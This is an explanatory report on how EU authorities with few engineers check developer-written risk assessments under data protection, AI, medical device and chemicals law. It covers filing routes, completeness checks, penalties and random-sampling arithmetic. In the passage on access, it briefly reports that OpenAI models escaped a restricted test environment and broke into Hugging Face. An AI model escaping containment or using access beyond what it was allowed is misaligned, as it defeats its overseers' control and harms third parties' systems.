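# How regulators verify developer-written risk assessments when they lack technical staff

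## What developers must write, and who checks it

In a risk assessment, a product's developer states what harm the product could do, how likely that harm is and what the developer has done about it. European Union law requires one for many AI systems, for medical devices and for risky uses of personal data, and the company that builds or runs the system usually writes it. A public authority then has to judge whether the assessment is sound. It works from the file, which contains the assessment and the technical documentation and test results behind it. Many of these authorities employ very few engineers.

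### Why developers assess their own systems

The arrangement is much older than AI regulation. Since the 1980s the EU has regulated most industrial products by writing broad safety requirements into law and leaving manufacturers to show that their goods meet them. This procedure is legally called conformity assessment, and it is called internal control when no outsider checks the manufacturer's work before sale. According to the preamble to Decision 768/2008/EC, the EU's template for product laws, the manufacturer is best placed to do the assessment because it knows its own design and production process in detail.

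Before 2018, data protection law generally required organisations to notify their national authority of the personal data they processed, and some kinds of processing needed its authorisation. EU legislators abolished general notification in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) because they judged that it took time and money and did not always protect people better. They replaced it with accountability, under which the organisation assesses the risk itself and must be able to prove that it did. In interviews for *GDPR in practice* (2024), a study by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), several officials regretted the change, saying it had affected their ability to advise researchers.

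The preamble to the AI Act of 2024 (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) gives a more awkward reason why legislators kept outside assessment narrow, at least for the first years. Professional certifiers knew product safety, but software that ranks job applicants, for instance, poses different kinds of risk. This argument rests on a shortage of expertise and doesn't show that developers judge themselves well.

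The authority is therefore at a disadvantage. The developer chose which tests to run, on which data and with what pass mark, and then which results to report. The authority cannot tell from the file alone whether the developer left out a failure. The developer also earns nothing from the product until it is on sale, which is a reason to interpret doubtful results favourably. Many bad files were probably written honestly by people who did not see the risk, and a reviewer has to catch those as well.

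### What the documents contain

The shortest of the documents is the data protection impact assessment (DPIA), which Article 35 GDPR requires before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Its author is the controller, the organisation that decides why and how to use the personal data. That is often the customer who bought an AI system and not the firm that built it. Article 35(7) sets a minimum of four elements:

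- a systematic description of the processing and its purposes
- an assessment of whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to those purposes
- an assessment of the risks to the rights and freedoms of the people concerned
- the measures the controller plans against those risks, including safeguards and security

The article prescribes no method, no test and no numerical threshold.

Usually nobody outside the organisation sees a DPIA before the processing begins. The exception is prior consultation under Article 36, which requires a controller to consult the authority first if its DPIA leaves a high risk unmitigated. The controller itself rates this residual risk, the risk that remains after counting the safeguards, and if it rates the risk as moderate, it does not have to submit the DPIA before processing. Authorities told FRA that they receive very few requests for prior consultation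 and that DPIAs themselves are scarce. The officials attributed this to controllers not fully understanding the risks, especially when they develop AI systems. Controllers with an incentive to find that no high risk remains would produce the same low numbers, and the interviews cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

The heaviest duties in the EU's AI Act apply to high-risk AI systems. These are either systems for one of the uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring, credit scoring and policing, or safety components of certain products that other EU laws already regulate. Article 9 requires the provider, the Act's word for the developer, to run a risk management process over the system's whole life. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. It estimates them for the intended use and for foreseeable misuse, revises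 the estimates with data gathered after release, and adopts measures until it judges the remaining risk acceptable. The provider must also test the system against metrics and thresholds that it sets itself in advance.

Article 11 requires the provider to complete the technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. Annex IV lists the contents in nine points. The first is a general description of the system and its intended purpose. The second covers the main design choices and the assumptions behind them, the origin and labelling of the training data, the arrangements for human oversight, and the validation procedures, including test logs and test reports that the responsible staff have dated and signed. The provider must also describe the system's known limitations, including its accuracy for particular groups of people, and explain why the chosen performance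 metrics suit the system. A separate point covers risk management under Article 9. The remaining points cover later changes, the technical standards applied, the formal declaration of conformity and the plan for monitoring after release.

For most Annex III uses, no outsider reads any of this before launch, because the Act prescribes internal control. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that maintains a guide to the Act, writes that outside assessment applies in certain circumstances to biometric systems, and to AI in products that already need such an assessment under the law covering those products. The assessor is a notified body, an organisation designated by a state and usually private and paid by the manufacturer. But a product with a high-risk AI component does not automatically need assessment by a notified body, according to the preamble of the European Parliament and Council's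 *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act. If the product law lets the manufacturer rely on harmonised technical standards instead, the manufacturer can still do so.

A provider can also decide for itself, without anyone's approval, that its system is not high-risk. If it concludes that the system falls under a listed use but poses no significant risk of harm, it documents that conclusion and registers the system in an EU database. Authorities may ask to see the reasoning.

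Medical device law has a stricter outside check. Annex II to the Medical Device Regulation (Regulation (EU) 2017/745) requires the manufacturer to describe the device and its intended purpose, supply the labels and instructions, and document design and manufacture. The manufacturer must also show how the device meets each applicable safety and performance requirement, explain how it manages risks and weighs benefits against them, and provide the results of verification and validation, including clinical evidence. Annex III adds the plan for surveillance after sale. Manufacturers of the lowest-risk devices mostly certify their own products. For the higher classes, which include most software that informs diagnosis or treatment, a notified body must issue a certificate before sale, but in the middle classes it reads the technical documentation for only a sample of devices. The public authority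 normally sees the documentation only if it asks.

General-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and be built into other companies' products, fall under separate rules. Providers of the largest models, those that may pose "systemic risks", have extra duties that include model evaluation and risk assessment (Marcelin, 2026, *Enforcement of the AI Act*, European Parliament research service). These are large-scale risks: chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyber offence, and loss of control over the model. Providers that have signed the EU's code of practice write up this work in a Safety and Security Model Report, which describes the model, the risks they identified, the evaluations they ran, the safeguards they added, and their reasons for considering the remaining risk acceptable. They normally send the report to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that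 supervises these models, by the time the model reaches the market.

The model report is unusual because a public authority receives it without having to ask. But the provider needs no approval to release the model, and signing the code is voluntary. According to the 2026 amending regulation, such codes also have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a signatory complies with the law.

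### Timetable and division of powers

None of the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026 and August 2027, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were behind schedule.

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on prohibited AI practices |
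| 2 August 2025 | Duties of providers of general-purpose AI models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's powers to enforce those duties; transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate material or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products |
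| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for older high-risk systems intended for use by public authorities |

The first files will probably arrive slowly even then, because a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is exempt until its design changes significantly. If one unit was lawfully marketed before that date, later units of the same type and model are exempt too. The exemption has a fixed end date only for systems meant for public authorities.

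The AI Office alone supervises general-purpose models. Since the amendment, it also supervises AI inside very large online platforms and search engines, and most AI systems whose provider belongs to the same corporate group as the underlying model's provider. National market surveillance authorities, which check products already on the market, supervise other systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions. The national authorities can demand a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. The Commission can request information about general-purpose models, obtain access to evaluate them, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026).

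The Commission has begun to use these powers. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). By late November, the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents (Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). These actions all concern models. There is no enforcement record for high-risk systems, so there is no evidence from the AI Act on how often authorities recognise a faulty file when they read one. That evidence has to come from older regimes with the same basic procedure, chiefly the enforcement of DPIAs and the certification of medical devices.

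### Who there is to read the files

Before the Commission's enforcement powers began, its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, told the European Parliament that the AI Office had more than 140 staff. Over 40 of them worked in its AI safety unit, and most of that unit had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*. Those figures imply that the unit had at least 21 people with technical backgrounds to cover all the large general-purpose models sold in the EU.

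Other staff counts differ slightly. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported 36 people in the evaluation unit in late July. The *New York Times*, cited by Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, reported about 40 in the safety unit in September. Politis (2026), in *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*, reported 71 people across the unit for the most advanced models and the unit for regulation and compliance, with about 40 more posts expected during 2027.

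The 40 posts planned for 2027 may do little for the supervision of models. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed to widen the AI Office's remit and estimated that the new tasks would take 53 full-time posts, 15 of which the Commission could fill by moving existing staff. If the 40 posts are largely the 38 left to recruit, they will go to the new tasks. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* reports that the think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 staff for model supervision alone by 2030. Money is only part of the difficulty. Staff must be EU citizens, there is pressure to balance nationalities, and Europe has few technical AI experts, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*.

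Some national authorities do not exist yet. Member States had until 2 August 2025 to designate a market surveillance authority and a notifying authority, which designates and monitors notified bodies. On 17 June 2026 the Future of Life Institute counted nine states that had designated both. Another twelve had made partial progress, with a bill, an announcement or a single appointment, and six had designated neither. The Act requires these authorities to have adequate staff and requires states to report on the authorities' resources to the Commission, but nobody seems to have published how many people they employ for AI Act work or how many of them are engineers.

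Countries have assigned this work to different kinds of bodies. Cyprus has given all of it to its Commissioner of Communications. Ireland has designated 15 existing bodies, and Finland has divided the work among regulators that include its energy authority and its medicines agency. A medicines agency's expertise in its own field helps, but when the work is divided this way, each body needs its own access to someone who can understand a test report on a machine learning system. Denmark and Malta have named their data protection authorities among the market surveillance authorities, and Luxembourg proposes to make its own the main one.

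The staffing of data protection authorities is also the best documented. For the 2024 study, FRA held 70 interviews across all 27 Member States between June 2022 and June 2023, usually with the head of the authority, an official for international cooperation and an official who handled complaints or investigations. Interviewees in only six states considered their authority's staffing sufficient for its mandatory work. One authority had two IT experts in total. Interviewees in almost ten states stressed that their authority had too few, and those in at least eight said it was hard to hire people who knew both technology and data protection.

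These views come from people with a reason to ask for more money, and FRA did not fact-check them. At two authorities, managers thought they had enough resources, but their own legal officers said they could not open certain investigations because they lacked resources. Other sources also suggest that authorities are short of staff, however. The European Data Protection Board, the authorities' joint body, recorded 23 authorities that called themselves understaffed in 2023, one fewer than the year before. A 2021 staff audit by Lithuania's justice ministry concluded that the country's authority needed twice as many people.

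### People, skills and access

Authorities can be understaffed in different ways, which call for different remedies. One is having too few people. The GDPR obliges data protection authorities to deal with every complaint, including trivial ones, and one official expected the year's total to pass 20,000. This work takes time away from investigations that authorities start on their own initiative, where they are most likely to examine a DPIA that nobody has complained about. A larger budget and a better way of choosing which files to open both help. Hiring engineers helps much less if they end up answering complaints.

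An authority can add staff and still lack skills. One official said staff grew 30 percent over two years, but some colleagues left within a year of arriving, mainly over pay. Interviewees in at least eight authorities said technology specialists moved to private companies once the authority had trained them. Training alone therefore partly benefits the private sector. Several authorities must also recruit through general civil service competitions, which tend to attract generalists. The remedies are higher pay, freedom to choose staff, and experts on loan from elsewhere.

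The third thing regulators lack is access to the system itself, and they would still lack it if every post went to a good engineer. A reviewer who has only the file can check it for gaps and contradictions, but cannot find out whether the system behaves as the file describes. Some officials told FRA that their authority could not buy portable forensic equipment for on-site investigations, and others said that in many Member States organisations under investigation have no duty to cooperate. Legal powers and equipment would help. The AI Act's powers have limits, though they look wide on paper. In July 2026 OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Act generally exempts testing before a model's release, so the breach fell into a murky area for enforcement, according to the *New York Times* account in Uuk.

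## Getting the file and testing whether it is complete

A file can reach a public authority by five routes. In most, the developer sends nothing until someone asks or it reports a problem itself.

| Route | What triggers it | What the authority receives |
|---|---|---|
| Routine submission | A product launch or a yearly deadline | A report written for the authority |
| Registration | The provider enters its system in a database | A short entry, without the file |
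| Prior consultation | The controller rates its residual risk as high | The DPIA and supporting documents |
| Request after a complaint or incident | A report from someone affected | The documents the authority asks for |
| Formal order or inspection | The authority's own decision | The documents it orders or finds |

Few developers routinely send regulators their risk assessments. In the EU, developers of the largest AI models send the AI Office their model reports if they have signed the code of practice, and very large online platforms send the Commission yearly risk assessments under the Digital Services Act. The preamble to the EU's 2026 amending regulation makes those platform assessments the starting point for examining AI built into a platform. But it also allows officials to use information obtained under one law to enforce the other only if the company agrees. The Commission may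 therefore have to request a relevant document it already holds.

Most other files stay with the company. The GDPR does not generally require a DPIA to be filed or published. Under the AI Act's internal control procedure, the provider keeps the technical documentation for ten years and hands it over when an authority makes a reasoned request. Since the 2026 amendment, equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights can get the documentation only through the market surveillance authority, unless another law lets them ask the company directly.

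Whether a regulator asks for the file often depends on whether someone has complained. The annual report of Sweden's data protection authority, IMY's *Årsredovisning 2025*, records 326 supervision cases opened in 2025, 312 of which began with a complaint. Many concerned private individuals' security cameras, where nobody would expect a DPIA. The authority wrote that its work on complaints had limited the investigations it could start itself. Estonia's authority had only 21 staff in 2022 but reported 102 investigations on its own initiative that year, in reply to a European Data Protection Board questionnaire (EDPB, 2023). The two authorities may count investigations differently, but the gap is large enough to suggest that a regulator with a small staff doesn't have to wait for complaints.

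### How often controllers consult

In 2020 the Polish website GDPR.pl asked Europe's data protection authorities how many requests for prior consultation they had received. Osiej and Czarnecki (2020), in *The requests for prior consultation*, reported 90 in Finland, 35 in Croatia, 30 in Sweden, 10 in the United Kingdom, 5 each in Latvia and Iceland, and 1 in Germany. These totals cover the first two and a half years of the GDPR and include only authorities that replied. They don't follow country size, although Iceland received nearly as many requests per inhabitant as Finland.

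Newer, single-year figures exist for some countries. Finland's authority, Tietosuojavaltuutetun toimisto, received 71 requests in 2022, well above its earlier average of just under 40 a year, but only 23 in 2023 and 11 in 2024. It introduced a new case management system in October 2023, so a change in how staff classify cases may explain part of the fall. Sweden's authority, IMY, received 16 requests in 2023, 12 in 2024 and 13 in 2025, about the same yearly rate as in the GDPR's first years. Nearly half of the 2025 requests concerned law enforcement, where Swedish law requires consultation more often, which leaves about seven from all other companies and public bodies in the country.

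There is no obvious source for a newer European total. In a questionnaire for the 2024 evaluation of the GDPR, the EDPB asked authorities for their numbers of complaints, investigations, corrective measures and fines. The copy that Estonia returned has no question about prior consultations.

### Why a controller would avoid a high rating

The controller's incentives help explain the low numbers. Suppose a company has added its safeguards and is unsure whether the remaining risk is high or medium. If it records a high risk, it must send the DPIA to the authority before it starts. The Irish Data Protection Commission's *Prior Consultation* guidance allows up to eight weeks for a reply, plus six more for complex cases, and warns that the authority may use any of its investigative and enforcement powers in response. If the company records a medium risk, it can start the same day without sending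 the DPIA to the authority. Companies are therefore likely to record doubtful cases as medium, even when they don't intend to deceive anyone.

Osiej and Czarnecki think companies misjudge their interests when they avoid consulting the authority. They describe the authority's answer as binding and argue that a company which has consulted faces practically no risk of later trouble. The Irish guidance is less reassuring, because the regulator gives written advice but reserves the right to enforce. Osiej and Czarnecki also report from their own practice in Poland that managers often avoid the authority for fear of fines. To test this explanation, they compared the numbers of consultation requests and fines in different countries. Finland, with 5 fines, and Germany, with 26, fit the explanation, but the United Kingdom had issued 3 fines and received only 10 requests. They concede that the data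 cannot establish a cause.

The counts may also have an innocent explanation, since the rule is meant to make controllers add safeguards until the risk is no longer high, and a controller that does so has no reason to consult the authority. An authority cannot tell from the counts whether controllers reduced the risk or rated it too low. To find out, it has to obtain some of the DPIAs that ended with a medium risk rating and check what lowered the rating.

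Legislators can also take the decision to consult away from the controller. In Ireland, regulations can make consultation mandatory for certain types of processing, regardless of how the controller rates the risk.

### Declaring a system not high-risk

The AI Act gives developers a similar choice. A high rating in a DPIA leads to one extra step, but a provider that classifies its system as high-risk under the Act takes on all of the Act's high-risk duties.

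The exemption for Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, in Article 6(3), applies only if the system meets at least one of four conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already completed
- it detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- it does preparatory work for an assessment

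A system that profiles people, meaning that it evaluates them automatically from their personal data, cannot use the exemption.

Providers that use the exemption must still register the system, but the European Union's 2026 amendment removed the requirement to include a short summary of the grounds for the provider's conclusion and a list of the countries where the system was on sale. The amendment's preamble presents this as a way to reduce costs without weakening protection. Officials must now make a request to read even a summary of the reasoning, but the entry still describes the system's intended purpose and names the condition the provider relies on. An official without technical training can compare those two statements and ask for the provider's written assessment if they don't fit. For instance, if a provider registers CV-scoring software for job applicants as "preparatory", the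 official should ask why the scoring isn't profiling.

The register gives the authority a list of providers that have claimed the exemption, whereas data protection authorities have no such list of DPIAs with a medium rating. But the register omits providers that decide their system falls outside Annex III, since they have nothing to register. It also omits AI in regulated products, whose classification often depends on whether the AI is a safety component. Under the amended definition, this depends partly on the purpose the manufacturer gives it. Software intended only for convenience or efficiency is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health or safety. A manufacturer that overlooks such a failure will treat its product as exempt, and no entry in the register will alert the authority.

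### The completeness check

When the file arrives, the reviewer first checks whether it is complete, which doesn't take an engineer. The law requires four elements in a DPIA and nine points in the technical documentation of a high-risk AI system. The reviewer marks each item as present, missing or present in name only, such as a heading with one sentence under it. The reviewer then checks that every annex mentioned in the text is attached, and that the test reports are signed, dated and about the version of the product on sale. Under the amended AI Act, small and mid-sized companies may use a simplified form, so the reviewer has to know which list applies.

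Files submitted for medical device certification often fail such a test. Notified bodies check that the documentation is complete before they review its content. For the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), each body estimated what share of its submissions had been satisfactory without a request for more information. In February 2026 only 14 of 52 bodies put that share above half, compared with 10 of 32 in October 2022 and 19 of 50 in June 2025. More than three years of experience with the new rules had brought no lasting improvement.

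The trade press article *Team NB survey shows slowdown in growth of MDR and IVDR certificates* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that 65 percent of submitted medical device files lack at least half of the required information. It attributes this to a statement by Team-NB, the European association of notified bodies for medical devices. The chart in Team-NB's *Medical Device Survey 2025* does not state its unit, but it very probably counts notified bodies rather than files. Its percentages for 2022 are 36, 44, 12 and 8, all multiples of 4 percent, and the association had 25 designated members that year, so each member would account for 4 percent. The 2025 figures for laboratory tests, a separate category, fit exact twelfths, which would be unlikely if the chart counted some 3,000 applications.

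The chart also uses the same bands as the Austrian survey, which explicitly counts notified bodies. If the chart counts them too, about 65 percent of the bodies found that no more than half of their submissions were complete. A submission that lacks one signed report counts as incomplete, so the figure doesn't measure how much was missing from a typical file. Neither survey can be used to calculate the share of incomplete files, because both count every body equally, however many clients it has.

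Notified bodies seldom refuse incomplete applications. By February 2026 they had refused 989 of about 31,900 applications, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute, and incompleteness made up a quarter of the reasons they gave. They evidently let most manufacturers supply what was missing. Poland's data protection authority was stricter with its first request for prior consultation, in October 2018. It gave no advice because the power of attorney was incorrect and required elements were missing, Osiej and Czarnecki report. Such a refusal saves the authority work but leaves unreviewed a project that its own controller considered risky. Asking for the missing parts is usually better, and the GDPR lets the authority suspend the deadline while it waits.

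A complete file can still be wrong. The accuracy report may be signed and dated even though the developer tested the product on unusually easy cases. The list of risks may leave out the most important one. Developers who know what reviewers look for can also pass a checklist more easily, and a consultant or a language model can write something under every heading. A completeness check identifies careless developers and makes the next stage of review possible, but passing it isn't evidence that the product is safe.

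### What to ask for

An authority that asks only for "the risk assessment" will normally get the latest and tidiest version. The Irish Data Protection Commission asks controllers for the DPIA with its ancillary documents, the responsibilities of each company involved, the purposes and means of the processing, the safeguards and the data protection officer's contact details. It can request more, and for an AI system it should. A fuller request would cover:

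- **Every version of the assessment, with dates.** If a rating fell from high to medium between two drafts, the later draft should contain a new safeguard that explains it. Versions also show whether the company wrote the assessment before launch or after the authority's letter, which matters because companies revise assessments under investigation, as Snap did when the UK regulator examined its chatbot.
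- **All annexes and every document the assessment cites.** Claims about safety often rest on a supplier's report that the company has never read.
- **Raw test results, including failed and abandoned tests.** The request should cover the test plan and the date on which the company set its pass marks, since a pass mark chosen after the results proves little.
- **The names and roles of the authors and approvers.** The authority needs to know whom to question. It should also ask for any written objections, including the advice of the data protection officer, which the GDPR requires controllers to seek.
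- **A signed statement that the set is complete,** or a list of what the company has withheld and why.

The wording of a request also matters legally, because it is hard to argue that a company answered a vague question incompletely. When the AI Office requests information about the AI systems it supervises, it must state the legal basis and purpose, specify what it wants and set a deadline. It can also order a company to preserve data and documents, and it makes sense to do this before revealing which test results look doubtful.

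### Penalties for incomplete or misleading answers

The AI Office can ask a company for information by simple request or by formal decision. The company may ignore a simple request, but if it replies, the information must be correct and not misleading. A formal decision obliges the company to answer. If it does not, the AI Office can impose a daily penalty of up to 5 percent of the company's average daily income or turnover until it does.

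Fines vary by law and type of product. The cap is the higher of the two amounts in each row, except for small and mid-sized providers of AI systems, who face the lower one.

| Conduct | Maximum fine |
|---|---|
| AI systems: incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in reply to an authority | €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide turnover |
| General-purpose AI models: the same conduct, or failure to answer a request | €15 million or 3% |
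| GDPR: failure to carry out a required DPIA or to consult | €10 million or 2% |
| GDPR: refusal to give the authority access to information | €20 million or 4% |

The GDPR has no separate fine for misleading answers, so an authority has to treat a misleading answer as a failure to cooperate or to provide the information it ordered.

A provider of a high-risk AI system can be fined up to 3 percent of turnover for breaching the requirements, but only up to 1 percent for misleading the authority about the breach. An authority that discovers the breach and the misleading answer can punish both. Until then, a provider that considers only the fines has more to lose by admitting a serious defect than by giving a misleading answer that nobody checks. The AI Office has a further deterrent, because it can reopen a case that it closed in return for a company's commitments if the company's information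 turns out to be incomplete, incorrect or misleading.

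## Deciding which files to examine

An authority with only a few reviewers cannot read every file it has the power to demand. It can choose files by following complaints, incident reports and whistleblower tips, by scoring files for risk and starting with the highest scores, or by drawing them at random. Each method misses some faults, so an authority that relies on only one will keep overlooking the same kinds of file.

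### What each method finds and misses

Complaints to an authority often come with evidence, and an official can follow one up without technical training because it concerns a particular person and event. But people can complain only about harm they notice. A job applicant rejected by software doesn't see the other applicants' scores, so she cannot know whether the software marks down women. Complaints also tend to be about whatever annoys people most, such as the private security cameras behind many of the Swedish authority's cases. Incident reports usually concern more serious harm, but they come after the damage, and only if someone connects it with the product.

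A whistleblower can tell a regulator what a file leaves out. An employee may know that the company failed a safety test and omitted the result. Article 87 of the AI Act extends EU whistleblower protection to people who report such breaches. But few people have such knowledge, and nobody can report a fault that the whole company has overlooked.

Risk scoring ranks files by features associated with harm or poor work, such as the number of people affected, the novelty of the technology and the company's record. Officials can score many of these features without an engineer. If the score is good, they find more faults per file, but they will still miss risks that nobody thought to include in it. The method can also reinforce itself. An authority that mostly checks hiring software will find most of its faults there, and will then score hiring software as high-risk again. If the score relies on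 the developer's own description of the product, the developer can easily avoid review by understating the risks.

Random selection finds fewer serious faults per file than a good risk score would, but its results also apply to the files nobody opened. If 60 percent of the files that drew complaints are faulty, the share among the remaining files could be 5 percent or 50 percent, because the faults may have caused the complaints. High-scoring files have the same problem, since officials picked them for looking suspicious. Randomly selected files differ from the rest only by chance, and the authority can calculate how large that difference is likely to be.

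To select files at random, a regulator needs a list of them. For AI systems it can use the EU register, but the results will then apply only to registered systems. A data protection authority has no such list, so it could select organisations at random and ask each for an inventory of its DPIAs. This would also reveal organisations that should have written a DPIA but did not.

### How many files to open

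The number of files an authority has to open depends on how common faults are and how well its reviewers recognise them. Let *p* be the share of files that are faulty and *d* the detection rate, meaning the share of faulty files that a reviewer recognises as faulty after opening them. The chance that a randomly drawn file is faulty and that the reviewer notices is *p* times *d*. The chance that one file yields nothing is therefore 1 − *pd*, and the chance that *n* files in a row yield nothing is (1 − *pd*)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one faulty file is what remains:

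1 − (1 − *pd*)ⁿ

Suppose 10 percent of files are faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault. An authority that wants a 95 percent chance of finding a faulty file must open at least 29 files, which leaves a 4.7 percent chance of finding none. If the reviewer recognises only 30 percent of faulty files, each file has a 3 percent chance of yielding a discovery, and the authority must open at least 99.

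| Share of files that are faulty | Files to open if *d* = 100% | If *d* = 50% | If *d* = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 119 | 199 |
| 10% | 29 | 59 | 99 |
| 30% | 9 | 19 | 32 |

An authority without technical staff is likely to be towards the right of this table. Better reading can save it more work than better selection. Raising the detection rate from 30 to 50 percent cuts the number of files to examine from 99 to 59. A risk score that raises the share of faulty files among those opened from 10 to 20 percent cuts the number to 49, but only a good score can achieve that.

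The formula holds only if the reviewer never mistakes a sound file for a faulty one, the pool is large, and the files are independent of each other. In a small pool, the reviewer needs to examine fewer files than the formula gives. If ten of 100 files are faulty, a reviewer who misses nothing needs 25 instead of 29. Files from one company often share a template and an author, so ten of them may all contain the same mistake or none at all, and the authority learns less from them than from ten files from ten companies.

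The average detection rate can also hide a type of fault that reviewers never notice. If reviewers always notice a missing test report but never a badly designed test, and missing reports account for 30 percent of the faulty files, the detection rate is 30 percent. Examining 99 files will very probably turn up a missing report, but these reviewers would not recognise a badly designed test even if they examined a thousand.

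### Estimating the overall share of faulty files

Finding one faulty file proves only that faulty files exist. To estimate how many there are, an authority needs a larger random sample and some idea of *d*, the share of faulty files its reviewers recognise. Suppose they open 100 randomly drawn files and judge 12 faulty. Allowing for chance, they would probably judge between 6 and 20 percent of all files faulty. This range estimates *pd*, so the authority has to divide it by *d* to estimate *p*, the true share of faulty files. If the reviewers recognise only 30 percent of faulty files, the true share is around 40 percent and could be anywhere from about 21 to 67 percent.

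The same correction applies when reviewers find no faults. An authority that examines 29 files and finds none faulty can be 95 percent confident that fewer than 10 percent of all files are faulty, but only if its reviewers miss nothing. If they detect only 30 percent of faulty files, up to a third of all files could be faulty. The authority can estimate its detection rate by having an outside expert reread some of the files, including ones that its own staff passed.

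Random selection can give some files a higher chance of being drawn than others. Suppose a register holds 200 systems with a high risk score and 800 with a low one. The authority draws 60 files from the first group and 40 from the second, and finds 18 and 4 faulty ones. That is 22 percent of the sample, but this rate is too high for the whole register because high-scoring systems make up 60 percent of the sample and only 20 percent of the register. To correct for this, the authority applies each group's rate to the whole group. Thirty percent of 200 is 60 files and 10 percent of 800 is 80 files, so about 140 of the 1,000 files, or 14 percent, are faulty. The authority can spend most of its time on the riskier systems and still estimate the total, as long as it draws at random within each group.

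### What the risk of a check is worth to a company

Selection also influences companies whose files nobody opens, because they cannot be sure of that in advance. Take a company that knows its file is faulty. If it faces a 5 percent chance of selection, a 50 percent chance that the reviewer recognises the fault and a fine of €10 million, its expected cost is:

0.05 × 0.5 × €10 million = €250,000

If correcting the fault would cost €400,000, a company that considered nothing else would leave it alone.

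This calculation treats the fine as certain once a reviewer finds the fault, although authorities often let companies correct a file first and courts reduce fines. It also assumes that the company knows the odds and sees a 2.5 percent chance of losing €10 million as equal to a €250,000 bill. A small company that such a fine would bankrupt has reason to be more careful. The calculation omits lawsuits, lost customers and orders to withdraw the product, and it covers only one draw. With a new draw every year for five years, the chance of discovery rises to about 12 percent and the expected cost to about €1.2 million.

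The three factors multiply, so doubling the detection rate deters as much as doubling the number of files opened. If any factor is zero, so is the expected cost. If an authority opens only the files with the highest risk scores, companies that can predict a low score can expect their files not to be opened, so the checks don't deter them. Randomly checking a few low-scoring files prevents this, even if those checks seldom find anything.

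### Sampling medical device files

Notified bodies follow a detailed rule when they sample the files of medical devices in the two middle risk classes, IIa and IIb. Most class IIb implants are exempt from sampling, and the bodies read all their files. For the other devices, Team-NB's *MDR Certification Process* (2026) confirms that notified bodies use the method in the Medical Device Coordination Group's *Guidance on sampling of MDR Class IIa / Class IIb* (2019). The group consists of representatives of the Member States, and its guidance is not legally binding.

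Before issuing a certificate, the notified body reads the file of at least one representative device from each group of similar devices or, in the lower of the two middle risk classes, from each broader category. It then reads at least one file a year. Over the certificate's life of at most five years, it should cover every group and category and read the files for 15 percent of the devices in each. The 2019 text allows a minimum of 5 percent during a manufacturer's first certificate under the new rules. A December 2024 revision changed only the footnote about that reduction, according to QbD Group's *Revision of MDCG 2019-13 released*.

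For a group of 100 devices, examining 15 percent means examining 15 files over five years. If ten of the 100 files were faulty and the body chose at random, it would have roughly an 80 percent chance of drawing at least one faulty file. With 5 files, the chance would be about 42 percent. These figures assume that the reader recognizes every faulty file drawn. If the reader recognized only 30 percent of them, the chance of detecting at least one would fall to about 37 percent with 15 files and 14 percent with 5.

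The guidance tells the bodies to select devices "on a representative basis", which in practice means covering the range of products, and then to give priority by risk. Novel devices usually come before familiar ones. The bodies should not return to a device while others remain unread, unless incident reports or other new information give them a reason to. They must record why they chose each file. This is a sensible way to look for faults, but because the files are not chosen at random, the share of faulty ones is not an estimate for the manufacturer's whole range.

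The MDCG guidance requires the body to read each sampled file in the same depth as files for the highest-risk devices, and to keep a record that would let an outsider follow the assessor's judgements. This keeps the detection rate up while reducing the number of files, which is better than reading more files less carefully if skilled readers are available. The guidance doesn't require the bodies to publish how many sampled files had serious faults, so outsiders cannot judge from it whether 15 percent is too much or too little. The industry association MedTech Europe (2025) argues that the current sampling of laboratory tests adds little value.

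### Checks of chemical dossiers

Chemicals regulation offers better figures. Under the EU's REACH regulation, companies that make or import at least one tonne of a substance a year must write a dossier to register it. The dossier describes the substance's properties and uses and, for larger volumes, assesses its risks. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) checks some of these dossiers. It employs scientists for this work, so a less expert authority would probably recognise fewer faults than ECHA does.

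REACH originally required ECHA to check at least 5 percent of the dossiers in each tonnage band. By the end of 2013, ECHA had checked 1,063 of the 17,551 dossiers (6.0 percent) that companies had submitted in the highest band for the 2010 deadline, according to its *Evaluation under REACH Progress Report 2013* (2014). In the lowest band it had checked 3 of 727. Companies that register the same substance share hazard data, so the 1,130 dossiers checked across all bands covered at least part of the information on about a third of the substances.

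ECHA chose some dossiers at random and read them in full. It chose others because something in them caused concern, such as many arguments for replacing a standard test with data from a similar substance. For a third kind of check, it used software to search the whole database for likely gaps in particular data, such as evidence on cancer, and read only that part of the dossier. About 14 percent of its checks were random at the time of its report on 2012. ECHA said it kept random checks because they built up an overall picture of compliance, avoided bias in selection and helped to improve the criteria for the other checks.

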